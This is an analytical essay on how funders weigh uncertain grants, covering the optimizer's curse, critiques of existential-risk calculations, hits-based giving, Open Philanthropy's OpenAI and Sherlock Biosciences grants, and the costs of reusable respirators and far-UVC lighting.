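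*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler 2006) named this effect and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's example, reproduced in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, it would appear to be worth about 2. The gap between apparent and true value shrinks when the options differ a lot in true value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed while correcting an error in their simulations.

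A foundation that funds every proposal whose estimated cost-effectiveness is above a bar will fund some that deserve it and some that the program officer overrated. It will also reject some that the officer underrated, and nobody will discover those mistakes.

The optimiser's curse favours speculative grants because their estimates tend to have larger errors. In February 2026 the blogger titotal tested this on 30 simulated charities in *The best cause will disappoint you*. The charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were well studied, with errors of about 50 lives, and half were speculative, with errors of about 200. The two groups were equally effective on average. Over 10,000 runs, a speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. A funder who picked the well-studied charity with the highest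 estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate overall.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior, much as Karnofsky proposed. titotal's simulation did this by multiplying the well-studied estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. The funder then chose correctly between the two kinds about 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

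Those multipliers depend on titotal's assumption that the true effects of speculative charities vary no more than those of ordinary ones. If they varied four times as much, speculative charities would have the same 0.8 multiplier as ordinary ones. Many people who fund work on catastrophes believe something like this, and it is the premise of hits-based giving. The simulation can't establish whether they are right, but it does show that a high estimate is weak evidence that the best speculative grants are exceptionally good, so they need another reason to think so.

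A funder could estimate the right multipliers from a record of predicted and actual results. But titotal points out that such records mostly exist where the uncertainty was already small, and nobody can compile one for catastrophes that have not happened. GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, and believes that its detailed scrutiny of each programme already reduces it. It does discount some evidence heavily, for example multiplying the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because the case rests almost entirely on one experiment. titotal is only partly convinced, because GiveWell still judges each programme in isolation. However, titotal found hardly any discussion of the curse among groups that rank more speculative causes. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, a forum post, had the same worry about AI safety research, whose value is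 far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving people cash.

### How many future people are at stake?

Shrinking an estimate corrects for errors in it but not for what it leaves out. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that published calculations leave out a lot. He accepts for the sake of argument that future lives matter as much as present ones, but disputes how many anyone can expect to save.

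Thorstad begins with a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁶ future lives, so lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million of them. Thorstad objects that this calculation confuses the cumulative risk over a billion years with the risk in any one century. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction to about 2 in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, which is around 100,000 times as high. Even a tiny reduction in the cumulative risk would therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk per century, and people alive today have little influence over most of those centuries.

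Ord answered each of Thorstad's objections in the forum discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He agrees that humanity would need very low risk to last a billion years, but argues that a grant only has to help humanity survive until the risk falls for other reasons. He thinks Bostrom's argument works even if the chance of such a fall is only 1 in a million. He adds that risks this low do occur in nature, since nautiluses have survived for about 500 million years. The estimate of lives saved still depends heavily on that chance. At 1 in a million, Bostrom's 100 million lives become 100, although Ord's own guess at the chance is much higher.

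Thorstad's objection about background risk applies most directly to biosecurity. Preventing a pandemic achieves less if something else is likely to kill everyone soon afterwards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would otherwise last for about 10,000 centuries. At a constant extinction risk of *r* per century, humanity can expect to last only about 1/*r* more centuries, which is five at a risk of 20% and 100 at 1%. Thorstad also reads their calculation as assuming that $250 billion would reduce biological risk in every future century. He thinks it more realistic that spending today reduces the risk only in this century.

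The table gives the cost per year of life saved, with future people counted in full.

| Source of the risk estimate | Millett and Snyder-Beattie | With a 20% risk of extinction per century | With that risk, and a benefit in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $2,000 | $250 to $10,000 |
| Dangerous research | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
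| Past terrorism and war | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

(Thorstad lists the survey's lower estimate of the risk as 0.005, where Millett and Snyder-Beattie had 0.0005. The upper costs in that row apply his formula to the original number.)

Accounting for background risk multiplies the intervention's cost per year of life by 400, and also limiting the benefit to this century brings the total increase to 2,000 times. GiveWell's charities, at roughly $100 per year of life, are then more cost-effective than the intervention under every estimate in the last column. If the background risk is only 1% per century, accounting for it changes almost nothing by itself, and the two corrections together multiply the cost by about 100.

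A higher risk of extinction may not strengthen the case for reducing it. In a simple model that Thorstad describes on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, every century has the same value *v* and the same extinction risk, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *v* whatever the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut removes more danger but saves a future that is likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel. Even eliminating this century's risk entirely would be worth only one extra century. Ord agrees that high risk in later centuries has this effect, and made much the same point in his book *The Precipice*.

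The disagreement is mostly about whether the danger will last. If other threats posed a 20% risk this century and almost none afterwards, preventing an extinction-level pandemic would lose only a fifth of its value. Philosophers call this pattern of high risk followed by low risk the time of perils hypothesis. *Duration of the time of perils*, a forum entry, lists reasons from the researcher Carl Shulman for thinking that risk could fall and stay low. For instance, no local disaster could destroy a civilisation spread across space, and AI that reliably did what people wanted could block dangerous AI and enforce treaties for billions of years. Thorstad answered, in the discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that risk would have to fall quickly and keep falling. He also noted that one economic model of this decline simply assumes it is fast enough.

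Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that humanity will have the lifespan of a typical species. Ord considers it more contentious to assume that risk will stay high permanently. He calculates that a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would justify their figure. That is a fair defence of the average, but it also means that most of the expected value comes from unlikely and extremely long futures. Ord suggests that a better criticism would accept the estimates and question whether people should compare such gambles by their expected value.

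Thorstad's remaining objection is that Bostrom and others base future population on how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, whereas demographers base it on how many children people are likely to have. The worldwide average has fallen from more than five per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and many countries are well below the level that keeps a population steady. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. The philosopher William MacAskill's illustrative figure was 50 million billion, about two million times as many. If 30 billion people each lived for 80 years, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost estimates would rise about 4,000-fold. A funder should not multiply this increase by the correction for background risk, because both adjustments remove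 many of the same future people.

Ord doubts that anyone should extrapolate present birth rates for millions of years. He would add permanent population decline as one scenario among several, which would not change the average much. Thorstad expects some readers to object that groups with large families will eventually make up most of the population, but says that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size.

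*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a December 2025 reply by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, accepts that the corrections might make preventing extinction 100 or even 10,000 times less valuable. It argues that this hardly matters, because there is some chance that the future will hold 10⁵² happy people, or infinitely many. This is another case of Pascal's mugging, and Karnofsky's adjustment would discard most of the expected value that the argument relies on. One commenter objected that a small chance of infinite value would count in favor of every action, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

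Thorstad's corrections greatly affect the estimates that count future generations but barely affect those that count only people alive now. If permanently high risk or a shrinking population rules out a very large future population, a biosecurity grant has to be justified mainly by the protection it would give people alive today.

### Projects that make things worse

Thorstad also argues that if experts missed three factors as large as those in his objections, they have probably missed others, and some of those could change whether a project does good or harm.

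The basic formula for a grant's value multiplies positive numbers, so it can never give a negative answer, even if the grant does more harm than good. Suppose the early-warning network collects samples of dangerous viruses, and there is a 10% chance that an accident or theft would add a hundredth to the risk of the catastrophe. The network also has its original 50% chance of removing a thousandth. On balance it now adds one two-thousandth to the risk, so the grant that was expected to save 250 lives is expected to cause 250 deaths.

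A biosecurity grant could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Scientists have defended research that makes viruses more dangerous as a way to prepare for natural pandemics, but Millett and Snyder-Beattie used accidents in this same research to estimate the risk of extinction. An AI safety grant could backfire in a similar way if the methods it paid for helped companies build more powerful systems before anyone could control them. A range such as "between a thousandth and a hundredth of the risk" covers only degrees of success. A grant officer can include possible harms by estimating the chance and size of each separately.

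### Inputs chosen to clear the bar

People who want a grant to go ahead choose many of the inputs to its estimate. On the cautious guess, the network fell short of Coefficient's new bar, and an officer who believed in the network would need to raise its estimated cost-effectiveness eightfold to reach that bar. Doubling the probability of the catastrophe, the death toll and the share of the risk removed would be enough, and no reviewer could prove any of the three new figures wrong. Even an honest officer could arrive at them by rechecking only the inputs that seem pessimistic.

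Karnofsky wrote in 2011 that the more closely GiveWell examined a cost-effectiveness estimate, the more "unwarranted optimism" it found. According to GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, its staff then found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of such estimates for aid. Karnofsky also worried that if donors look only at the estimate, a charity does best by announcing a programme that is good in theory and publishing little about what it achieves.

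### Why calculate at all?

A programme officer who chooses the respirators over the network without calculating is still making an implicit judgement about how likely a pandemic is and how much each project would help, but colleagues can't see or challenge that judgement. Intuition is also subject to the optimizer's curse, and titotal expects the curse to be worse when people rank causes by gut feeling, because that introduces new ways to be wrong.

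Rough estimates are particularly useful for ruling projects out. Suppose someone asks for $10 million to prevent an outbreak that has a 0.1% chance of killing a million people. Even if the project were certain to work and nobody else would fund it, it would save 1,000 expected lives at $10,000 each. Coefficient's bar for global health works out to about $5,000 to save a person with 50 healthy years ahead of them. By this standard, a grant officer can turn the project down without estimating how well it would work, unless the outbreak is much more likely or more deadly than assumed.

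It is harder to show that a project is worth funding than to rule one out. In 2010 MacAskill, then called Will Crouch, defended a deworming charity by assuming that everything it spent outside its main programmes was wasted. The charity still looked excellent at a published cost of $3.40 per year of healthy life. GiveWell used this as an example of what can go wrong, because the cautious assumption about waste did not make the $3.40 figure more reliable.

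Karnofsky grants that outsiders can check a formula, but not an intuition, for fairness and consistency, and that people may use intuition as an excuse to believe what they like. But he thinks a very rough formula loses more in accuracy than it gains in openness. In such cases he would rather state an intuition, label it as one, and let others challenge it.

### Sequence and cluster thinking

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes two ways to combine a calculation with everything else a funder knows. A funder using sequence thinking breaks a decision into steps, makes a best guess at each one and accepts the conclusion that follows. A funder using cluster thinking looks at the decision from several angles and limits the influence of each according to how robust its conclusion is. Karnofsky calls a conclusion robust if it would probably survive more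 information and further thought.

His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccines twice, to allow for weak evidence and poor management. They cut the estimate for the space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, for similar reasons and because experts and past results favour the vaccines. These cuts divide the vaccine estimate by 4 and the space estimate by 8,000, so the space charity still has the higher estimate if it started more than 2,000 times as high. An estimate that counts future civilisations can easily be that high.

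A cluster thinker has the same information but treats the calculation for the space charity as one uncertain point in its favour. Expert opinion, past results and the quality of the organisation are more reliable, and they all favour the vaccines. A cluster thinker gives no more weight to a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another than to a shaky argument that it is ten times as good.

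Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions. A long chain of reasoning fails if a single step is badly wrong or missing, and successful forecasters usually combine several models without letting any one dominate. But he thinks sequence thinking is better for discovering new ideas, and probably scarcer. Cluster thinking tends to pull people towards conventional opinion, which can be a serious weakness in a new field. A funder who gave conventional opinion much weight would have been slow to start work on AI or pandemics.

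Cluster thinkers can also be frustrating to argue with. Karnofsky admits that he sometimes finds nothing wrong with an argument and still gives it little weight. To persuade someone who thinks this way, a programme officer has to make the estimate less uncertain, for instance by running a trial of the respirators' seals or finding independent evidence that supports the same conclusion.

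## When is a striking, risky grant a good bet?

Two years after defending cluster thinking, Karnofsky (2016) argued in *Hits-based giving* that a foundation should sometimes back ideas that most experts doubt and few studies support. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would fund projects that were more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value was high enough. He suspected that philanthropy, like venture capital, is a "hits business", in which a few enormous successes can make up for many failures.

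### The case for expecting to fail

Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Their expected value is the same, and he had no preference between them. But he expected the best risky grants to do more good than the best safe ones, partly because philanthropists, who don't have to make a profit or persuade voters, can support early and unpopular work that companies and governments avoid.

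He also pointed to history. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which is often credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors spent years on long shots that eventually changed the American legal profession. (Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good.)

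He conceded in a footnote that he might be looking only at survivors, but argued that these donors would all have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists in their fields. A short list limits how many donors he could have picked from, but not how many failed projects each one funded. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study this.

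Karnofsky thought a funder looking for hits should drop any rule that would have discouraged the biggest ones, even if the rule was sensible. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence beforehand, because good evidence usually means that someone else has already explored the idea and paid for it. It would not defer to expert consensus, since changing the experts' minds might be the hit, although Karnofsky would worry if nobody with experience agreed with him. It also would not avoid controversy or insist on a convincing public explanation. Programme officers wrote for their colleagues, and other staff prepared the public version later, so that officers would not shy away from grants that were hard to explain. Officers could also recommend funding their friends if they disclosed the connection and looked hard for opposing views.

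The remaining questions are mostly about how well somebody understands the project. A funder should still consider importance, neglectedness and tractability, imagine the best and worst plausible outcomes, and know why other funders have stayed away. In Karnofsky's ideal case, a trusted officer who knows the field deeply wants to support a person with an unusual approach. The idea sounds strange or even unattractive at first, and the officer has already thought about every objection Karnofsky raises. Many flashy grants would do badly by this standard, because a funder should wonder why nobody else has paid for a project that already fits conventional wisdom.

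But an officer can be well informed, thoughtful and excited about a bad bet. Karnofsky admitted that this way of giving carries a real risk of both being and appearing overconfident. He ruled out claiming certainty, jumping to conclusions and breaking ordinary ethical rules for the sake of an idea. Those are good standards of conduct, but they don't help a funder estimate a grant's odds of success.

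### What ten failures tell a funder

A small difference in the odds can change which grant is better. Suppose a safe grant is certain to do 4 units of good, and a striking grant at the same price does 50 units if it works and none if it fails. The striking grant is better if its chance of success is above 8%. At 10% it does 5 units of good on average, but at 5% it does only 2.5. The size of the benefit matters too, because a 10% chance of 40 units would be no better than the safe grant.

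Hardly anyone can tell a 10% chance of success from a 5% chance by judgement alone, and a funder's results don't do much to show the difference for a long time.

| Striking grants made | Chance that all fail, at 10% odds | Chance that all fail, at 5% odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |

A funder who starts out thinking that a 5% and a 10% chance of success are equally likely, and then sees ten grants fail, should be 63% confident that the true figure is 5%. Reaching 95% confidence would take 55 failures with no successes. These figures assume that the grants succeed or fail independently. If they all depend on the same theory about how AI will develop, the funder may learn little more from fifty failures than from one.

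An early success is weak evidence too. Ten safe grants produce 40 units, and a funder who makes ten striking grants beats that with a single hit. The chance of at least one hit is 65% if each grant has a 10% chance of success, and 40% if each has a 5% chance. At 5%, the striking grants are the wrong choice, but the funder still has a good chance of appearing to have chosen well.

### Thirty million dollars for OpenAI

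In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a young non-profit, paid at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI already had other large sources of money, and Open Philanthropy received no shares. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says it expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this proposal.

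Open Philanthropy reasoned that AI risk would matter most if AI capable of transforming society arrived within about 20 years. In that case, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that studied the risks without building the most advanced systems. Karnofsky could use his board seat to encourage research on making AI do what its developers intend, and Open Philanthropy would learn about the field and meet its leading researchers. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it wanted a position that let it respond to many possible situations rather than a bet on one line of research.

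The personal ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were unusually close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, which lets readers discount Karnofsky's judgement but doesn't give them an independent one. It also said that it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising organisations largely because of its technical advisers' views, though it talked to other AI laboratories and safety groups before deciding. In 2016 every grant needed approval from Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. If that was still the rule a year later, he was one of the two people who approved a grant that put him on OpenAI's board.

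Hoffman (2017) soon criticized the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculating that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman thought the money mattered little to OpenAI and the real benefit was an endorsement from a funder known for its concern about AI risk. Other critics have since argued that the grant helped OpenAI grow faster and so sped up the development of dangerous AI.

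These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because if $30 million was trivial to OpenAI, it can't have accelerated the company much. Defenders of the grant make the same point. OpenAI already existed, its original backers had promised up to $1 billion, and without the grant it would most likely have raised its next round a little sooner. But if the money did little harm for this reason, it also did little good, so the case for the grant rests on the board seat. Defenders say that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety, and that confidentiality prevents anyone from describing the results. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

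Open Philanthropy was right that OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, but that importance increased both the good and the harm a grant could do. Cotra later estimated the cost-effectiveness of the last dollar at $200 trillion per world saved. To match that, a $30 million grant needs to lower the chance of extinction by only about 1 in 7 million. If there was a 10% chance that the board seat would lower it by 1 in 100,000, the grant would be nearly seven times as good as the last dollar. But if there was also a 10% chance that Open Philanthropy's money and endorsement would raise the risk by 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit would be zero. A funder who knew only that OpenAI would matter enormously could not tell which of these cases was closer to the truth.

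Open Philanthropy also did not commit to a clear test. It planned informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal. One question for these reviews was whether the partnership had led to concrete differences at OpenAI "and/or changes in our thinking", a standard that almost any three-year partnership would meet.

### Sherlock Biosciences

Open Philanthropy's grant to Sherlock Biosciences had a more definite goal, which was to develop a quick, cheap test that could identify any human virus in a patient's sample. In January 2019 it recommended up to $17.5 million over five years for the company, which had recently spun out of laboratories at Harvard and the Broad Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Sherlock Biosciences — Research on Viral Diagnostics* also mentions a separate investment but not its size, so the full amount at stake is unclear.

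In *Explaining Our Bet on Sherlock Biosciences’ Innovations in Viral Diagnostics*, Youngs and Somerville (2019) described the kind of outbreak they wanted to stop. In 2015 a man returned to Seoul from the Middle East with MERS, a dangerous respiratory virus, and doctors took two weeks to identify it. By then the authorities had to quarantine around 17,000 people. More than 30 people died, and the outbreak cost billions of dollars. Youngs and Somerville hoped Sherlock's technology would let a hospital identify such a virus within an hour, possibly with only a strip of paper.

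Sherlock was a prestigious company whose nine founders included Feng Zhang, a pioneer of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and David Walt, who had co-founded the sequencing company Illumina. Open Philanthropy's officers at first assumed that Zhang's invention would succeed without their funding. They changed their minds when Sherlock told them that investors were more interested in other uses of the technology. Viral tests are a poor business because nobody knows when the next outbreak will come. Youngs and Somerville said that of 14 Ebola tests approved in one epidemic, only two were available in the next.

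This is why Open Philanthropy used both a grant and an investment. The investment would help the company survive, and the grant would make viral tests its first priority. The grant came with a budget and milestones, and a joint committee met often to discuss the research. Somerville thought Sherlock had a good chance of success, but also that Open Philanthropy was probably being too conservative if all the companies it invested in made money.

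The COVID-19 pandemic began a year later and gave Sherlock Biosciences an obvious opportunity. US regulators gave emergency authorisation to its laboratory test for the virus. In May 2020 Sherlock also announced $7.5 million in grant money from Open Philanthropy to speed up work on a home version. Sherlock wrote that Open Philanthropy was "advancing" the money, which could mean either a new grant or early payment of the existing one, so adding the two together could count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy later recommended a further $1.5 million investment for running costs and a trial of Sherlock's disposable tests for sexually transmitted infections.

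The diagnostics company OraSure bought Sherlock in December 2024 and spent $5 million on the acquisition that quarter, less than a third of the maximum value of the 2019 grant. Quartr's *OraSure Technologies (OSUR) M&A Announcement summary* (2026) lists up to $20 million more if US regulators approved Sherlock's first self-test, plus a small royalty on its sales for ten years. According to OraSure's *Form 8-K* (2024), that test was for chlamydia and gonorrhoea. Both are bacterial infections, so the product closest to the market would not detect any virus.

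OraSure applied for approval in December 2025 but withdrew the application in July 2026 after feedback from regulators. It says it plans to submit another (OraSure 2026). It also cut $22.6 million from its estimate of what it would still owe for the acquisition. In the same month, OraSure received emergency authorisation for a rapid Ebola test, but that test belongs to an older product line, so it isn't evidence that the Sherlock grant worked.

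So far the grant looks unsuccessful. Seven years later there is no cheap test for every virus, and the company's leading product is aimed at a market that OraSure values at $1.5 billion. Youngs and Somerville had identified this commercial pressure at the start, and the grant was probably too small or too short to overcome it. The company's low sale price is not part of this judgment, because Open Philanthropy was trying to prevent pandemics, and a poor investment can still produce a useful test. OraSure is still developing the CRISPR technology, so the grant could still succeed.

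One failed grant is almost no evidence of whether its odds of success were 10% or 5%. Funders can still learn something from it about which part of the plan was weak, but only if they wrote the plan down.

### Bets that a funder can check

The plan for Sherlock needed at least five things to happen. The company had to build the test, regulators had to approve it, clinics had to buy it, a clinic had to use it on the right patient, and officials had to act on the result. If each step had a 63% chance of happening once the previous steps had, the whole plan had a 10% chance of working. At 55% per step, it had a 5% chance. Splitting up the plan lets a funder ask a regulatory expert about one step and a hospital buyer about another, though the odds are still hard to guess.

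Early milestones also provide evidence much faster than hits do. Suppose two funders make ten grants each. Each of the better funder's grants has a 60% chance of reaching an early milestone, compared with 30% for the other funder's. For both funders, one in six of the grants that reach the milestone becomes a hit, so a grant's chance of becoming a hit is 10% for the better funder and 5% for the other, as before. If an observer who can't tell which funder is which sees that exactly three of one funder's ten grants reached the milestone, they can be 86% confident that this is the worse funder. Ten grants without a hit would have made them only 63% confident. This works only if the milestone is a step towards the goal. For a viral test, a prototype that works in the laboratory is a good milestone, but a favourable magazine profile of the founders is not.

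Milestones save the most money when a funder is willing to stop. Suppose a $10 million project has a 10% chance of success. A funder who always pays the full amount spends an average of $100 million per success. But suppose the funder can tell, after spending the first $1 million, which fifth of such projects are worth continuing, and half of those succeed. A funder who drops the rest spends an average of $2.8 million per project, or $28 million per success. If only a tenth of the projects were worth continuing, the overall odds would fall to 5%, but each success would still cost $38 million. A good stopping rule therefore limits how much a funder loses by overestimating the odds.

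Open Philanthropy already did something like this with new groups. Karnofsky (2015), in *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 3*, suggested starting with $100,000 to $250,000 when a team had little track record. That would pay a small team for a year or two and give any later funder something to judge. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MATS was of this kind. For the largest grants, Karnofsky wanted to evaluate both the idea and the people. The OpenAI grant ended after three years unless Open Philanthropy renewed it, which limited the cost, but it had no published milestone that would have ended it sooner. The Sherlock grant had milestones, but Youngs and Somerville did not describe them or say what would happen if the company missed them.

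A strict stopping rule can also end a grant that would have succeeded later. Karnofsky contrasted *Money Well Spent*, a guide to philanthropy that recommends clear goals and milestones from the start, with an essay on political advocacy that recommends judging an organisation by its reputation and ability to adapt. He wanted regular targets for malaria nets but was willing to wait on risky work with a distant goal, and he noted that Open Philanthropy often set only long-term or very general goals. Such goals are reasonable for a 20-year campaign to change the law, but they are harder to defend for a company developing a test, because the company can report every few months on how many viruses the test detects.

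Even where a funder can't set a useful milestone, an officer can write down a forecast, such as a 40% chance that a company will have a working prototype within two years. Open Philanthropy's staff have made many such forecasts. The several hundred covered in a review it published in 2022 were fairly well calibrated, meaning that events that staff gave a 70% chance happened roughly 70% of the time. But staff usually scored their own forecasts, and the ones that had come due were not a random sample.

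Good calibration on such questions doesn't show that officers can pick hits. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If striking grants succeed 5% of the time, an officer who always says 5% will average 0.0475, and one who always says 10% will average 0.05. The scores are almost identical, but the second officer would choose the striking grant over the safe one every time, and would do 2.5 units of good on average instead of 4.

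## Which biosecurity projects hold up when they are costed?

Programme officers can't check their judgement against pandemics that never happen, but they can find out what a mask costs and how long it lasts in storage. A project may fall short because the technology doesn't work, because it reduces risk too little for the money, or because someone else would have paid for it anyway. Cheaper manufacturing could make an overly expensive project worth funding, but not one that a government was about to fund.

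### Reusable respirators

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who co-wrote the 2017 estimates of extinction risk, now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that a group of philanthropists could buy elastomeric respirators for 30 million essential workers for $300 million. When the next severe pandemic arrived, workers such as those who run power stations and water plants would receive one at home. The model he favours filters out 99% of particles, whether the wearer is breathing in or out. If an infected person and a healthy one both wear it, only 1 particle in 10,000 gets through, which he thinks would stop even measles. One set of filters lasts for six months of use.

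The $300 million figure assumes a price of $10 per mask. Snyder-Beattie's interviewer had paid about $50, but Snyder-Beattie expects cheaper silicone, a single filter and large orders to lower the price. He also assumes a shelf life of 20 years, which brings the cost to 50 cents per worker per year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* gives a price of $20 to $40 per mask and a shelf life of 10 years for the facepiece and five for the filters. Its estimate of about $3 per worker per year spreads the middle of that price range over 10 years and doesn't include replacement filters.

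| Price per mask | Shelf life | Cost per worker per year | 30 million workers for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 years | $0.50 | $300 million |
| $10 | 10 years | $1 | $600 million |
| $30 | 10 years | $3 | $1.8 billion |
| $50 | 10 years | $5 | $3 billion |

(These figures leave out storage, delivery and replacement filters.)

Even at $30 each, reusable masks are much cheaper to stockpile than disposable N95s. Giving 30 million workers one N95 a day for six months would take 5.4 billion N95s. They cost 50 cents to $1 each and have a five-year shelf life, so keeping that many in stock for 20 years would cost $11 billion to $22 billion. Powered respirators, which blow filtered air to the wearer, protect better than either, but they cost $600 to $2,500 each, according to *The four pillars*, a forum post that sets out the strategy Snyder-Beattie described. Equipping the same workers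 with them would cost $18 billion to $75 billion, which is too much for the extra protection in most pandemics.

The Federation of American Scientists puts the chance of a pandemic in the next 20 years at 4% to 11% or more, based on history. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, of a 50% chance within 25 years of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID, which is equivalent to about 43% over 20 years. On the most favourable figures, a funder pays $10 per worker for a mask that has a 43% chance of being needed, or $23 for each worker equipped in a pandemic. On the less favourable figures, the funder pays $60 per worker and the chance is 4%, which comes to $1,500.

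At Coefficient's global health bar of roughly $5,000 per life, the mask would have to save 1 in 215 workers who receive one in the first case, and almost 1 in 3 in the second. For most people of working age, COVID's fatality rate was lower than either figure. The hypothetical foundation with $10 million to spend could buy a million masks at $10 each. To save 30,000 people, the masks would have to save 3% of their wearers.

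Snyder-Beattie's argument also depends on the protected workers keeping other people alive. *The four pillars* reports that protecting 12 to 45 million people would probably be enough to keep American infrastructure running. If that saved 1% of the population, every nine masks would save one life, at a cost of about $200 to $13,000 per life. The $200 figure is too optimistic, because most pandemics as bad as COVID would not threaten the power supply.

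Some workers may also wear the masks improperly or not at all. Snyder-Beattie admits that healthcare workers dislike them because they look frightening and muffle speech. Condensation builds up inside, beards break the seal, and he had not worn one for a full working week. He says the model fits 90% of faces without training. But *Examining the Roles of Training, Fit Testing, and Safety Climate*, a study of reusable respirators in healthcare, explains that workers still need a fit test and must learn to clean the mask between patients and shifts. The CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* tells employers to find out which models their staff have already tested. A single national design would make this difficult.

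If the mask fits 90% of workers and about half of those wear it correctly, the cost per protected worker roughly doubles. Disagreement about the likelihood of a pandemic matters more, because it changes the cost about tenfold. Experts at a meeting held by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) discussed fit, cleaning, storage and acceptance, and still wanted reusable respirators added to stockpiles immediately.

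Governments are not buying many, so a philanthropic stockpile would probably not replace a public one. Snyder-Beattie knew of only one large order, from the US Department of Defense. The national stockpile concentrates on specialised products that are hard to buy commercially, according to *Preparedness Starts with Ready Jurisdictions* (2026) from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency. ASPR's *Jurisdictional Stockpile Program* encourages states and localities to store ordinary supplies themselves, but the Federation reports that many states have been discarding what they bought in 2020. ProEquip, a Coefficient grantee, is already working on a stockpile for American essential workers.

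Persuading employers to pay for respirators could be cheaper still. The Federation wants infrastructure operators that receive federal emergency money to keep one reusable respirator per critical worker. At $3 per worker a year, covering 50 million workers would cost employers $150 million a year. If a $1 million campaign raised the chance of such a rule by two percentage points, it would add an expected $3 million of respirator spending a year. *Two recent grants supporting next-gen PPE policy advocacy* describes grants of this kind from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving.

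### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaner air protects people who aren't wearing masks, including those who don't yet know there is an outbreak. Filters and ventilation remove germs from a room, and ultraviolet lamps inactivate them. Conventional germicidal lamps can harm skin and eyes, so installers put them near the ceiling or inside ducts. Far-UVC lamps use a shorter wavelength that appears safe to shine directly on people.

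*Exploring Far-UVC* (Benzo, 2025) reports that in one of the most promising far-UVC experiments, the lamps removed germs as fast as 184 complete air changes per hour would. American guidance recommends at least five air changes per hour, and operating theatres need 20. Adding 184 to an existing five would lower the concentration of germs in a well-mixed room by about 97%.

The reduction across a whole country would be much smaller than that, because people also infect each other at close range and in rooms without lamps. If half of infections happen in places with lamps, even perfect lamps prevent only half. Founders Pledge's *Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?* estimates that germicidal light reduces airborne spread by 30% to 75%. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, a forum report, estimates that widespread ventilation, filtration and ultraviolet light together would cut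 the spread of a measles-like pathogen by 68%. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, each would still infect almost five, and the outbreak would keep growing. The same cut would be just enough to stop a disease that each infected person would otherwise pass to three others.

*Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks [revised]* finds that conventional ultraviolet systems are already more cost-effective than other ways of cleaning indoor air, while far-UVC is too expensive for mass use. Filters up to hospital standards are relatively good value and also remove pollution. Snyder-Beattie supports more research on far-UVC but doubts that anyone could install it everywhere within two years.

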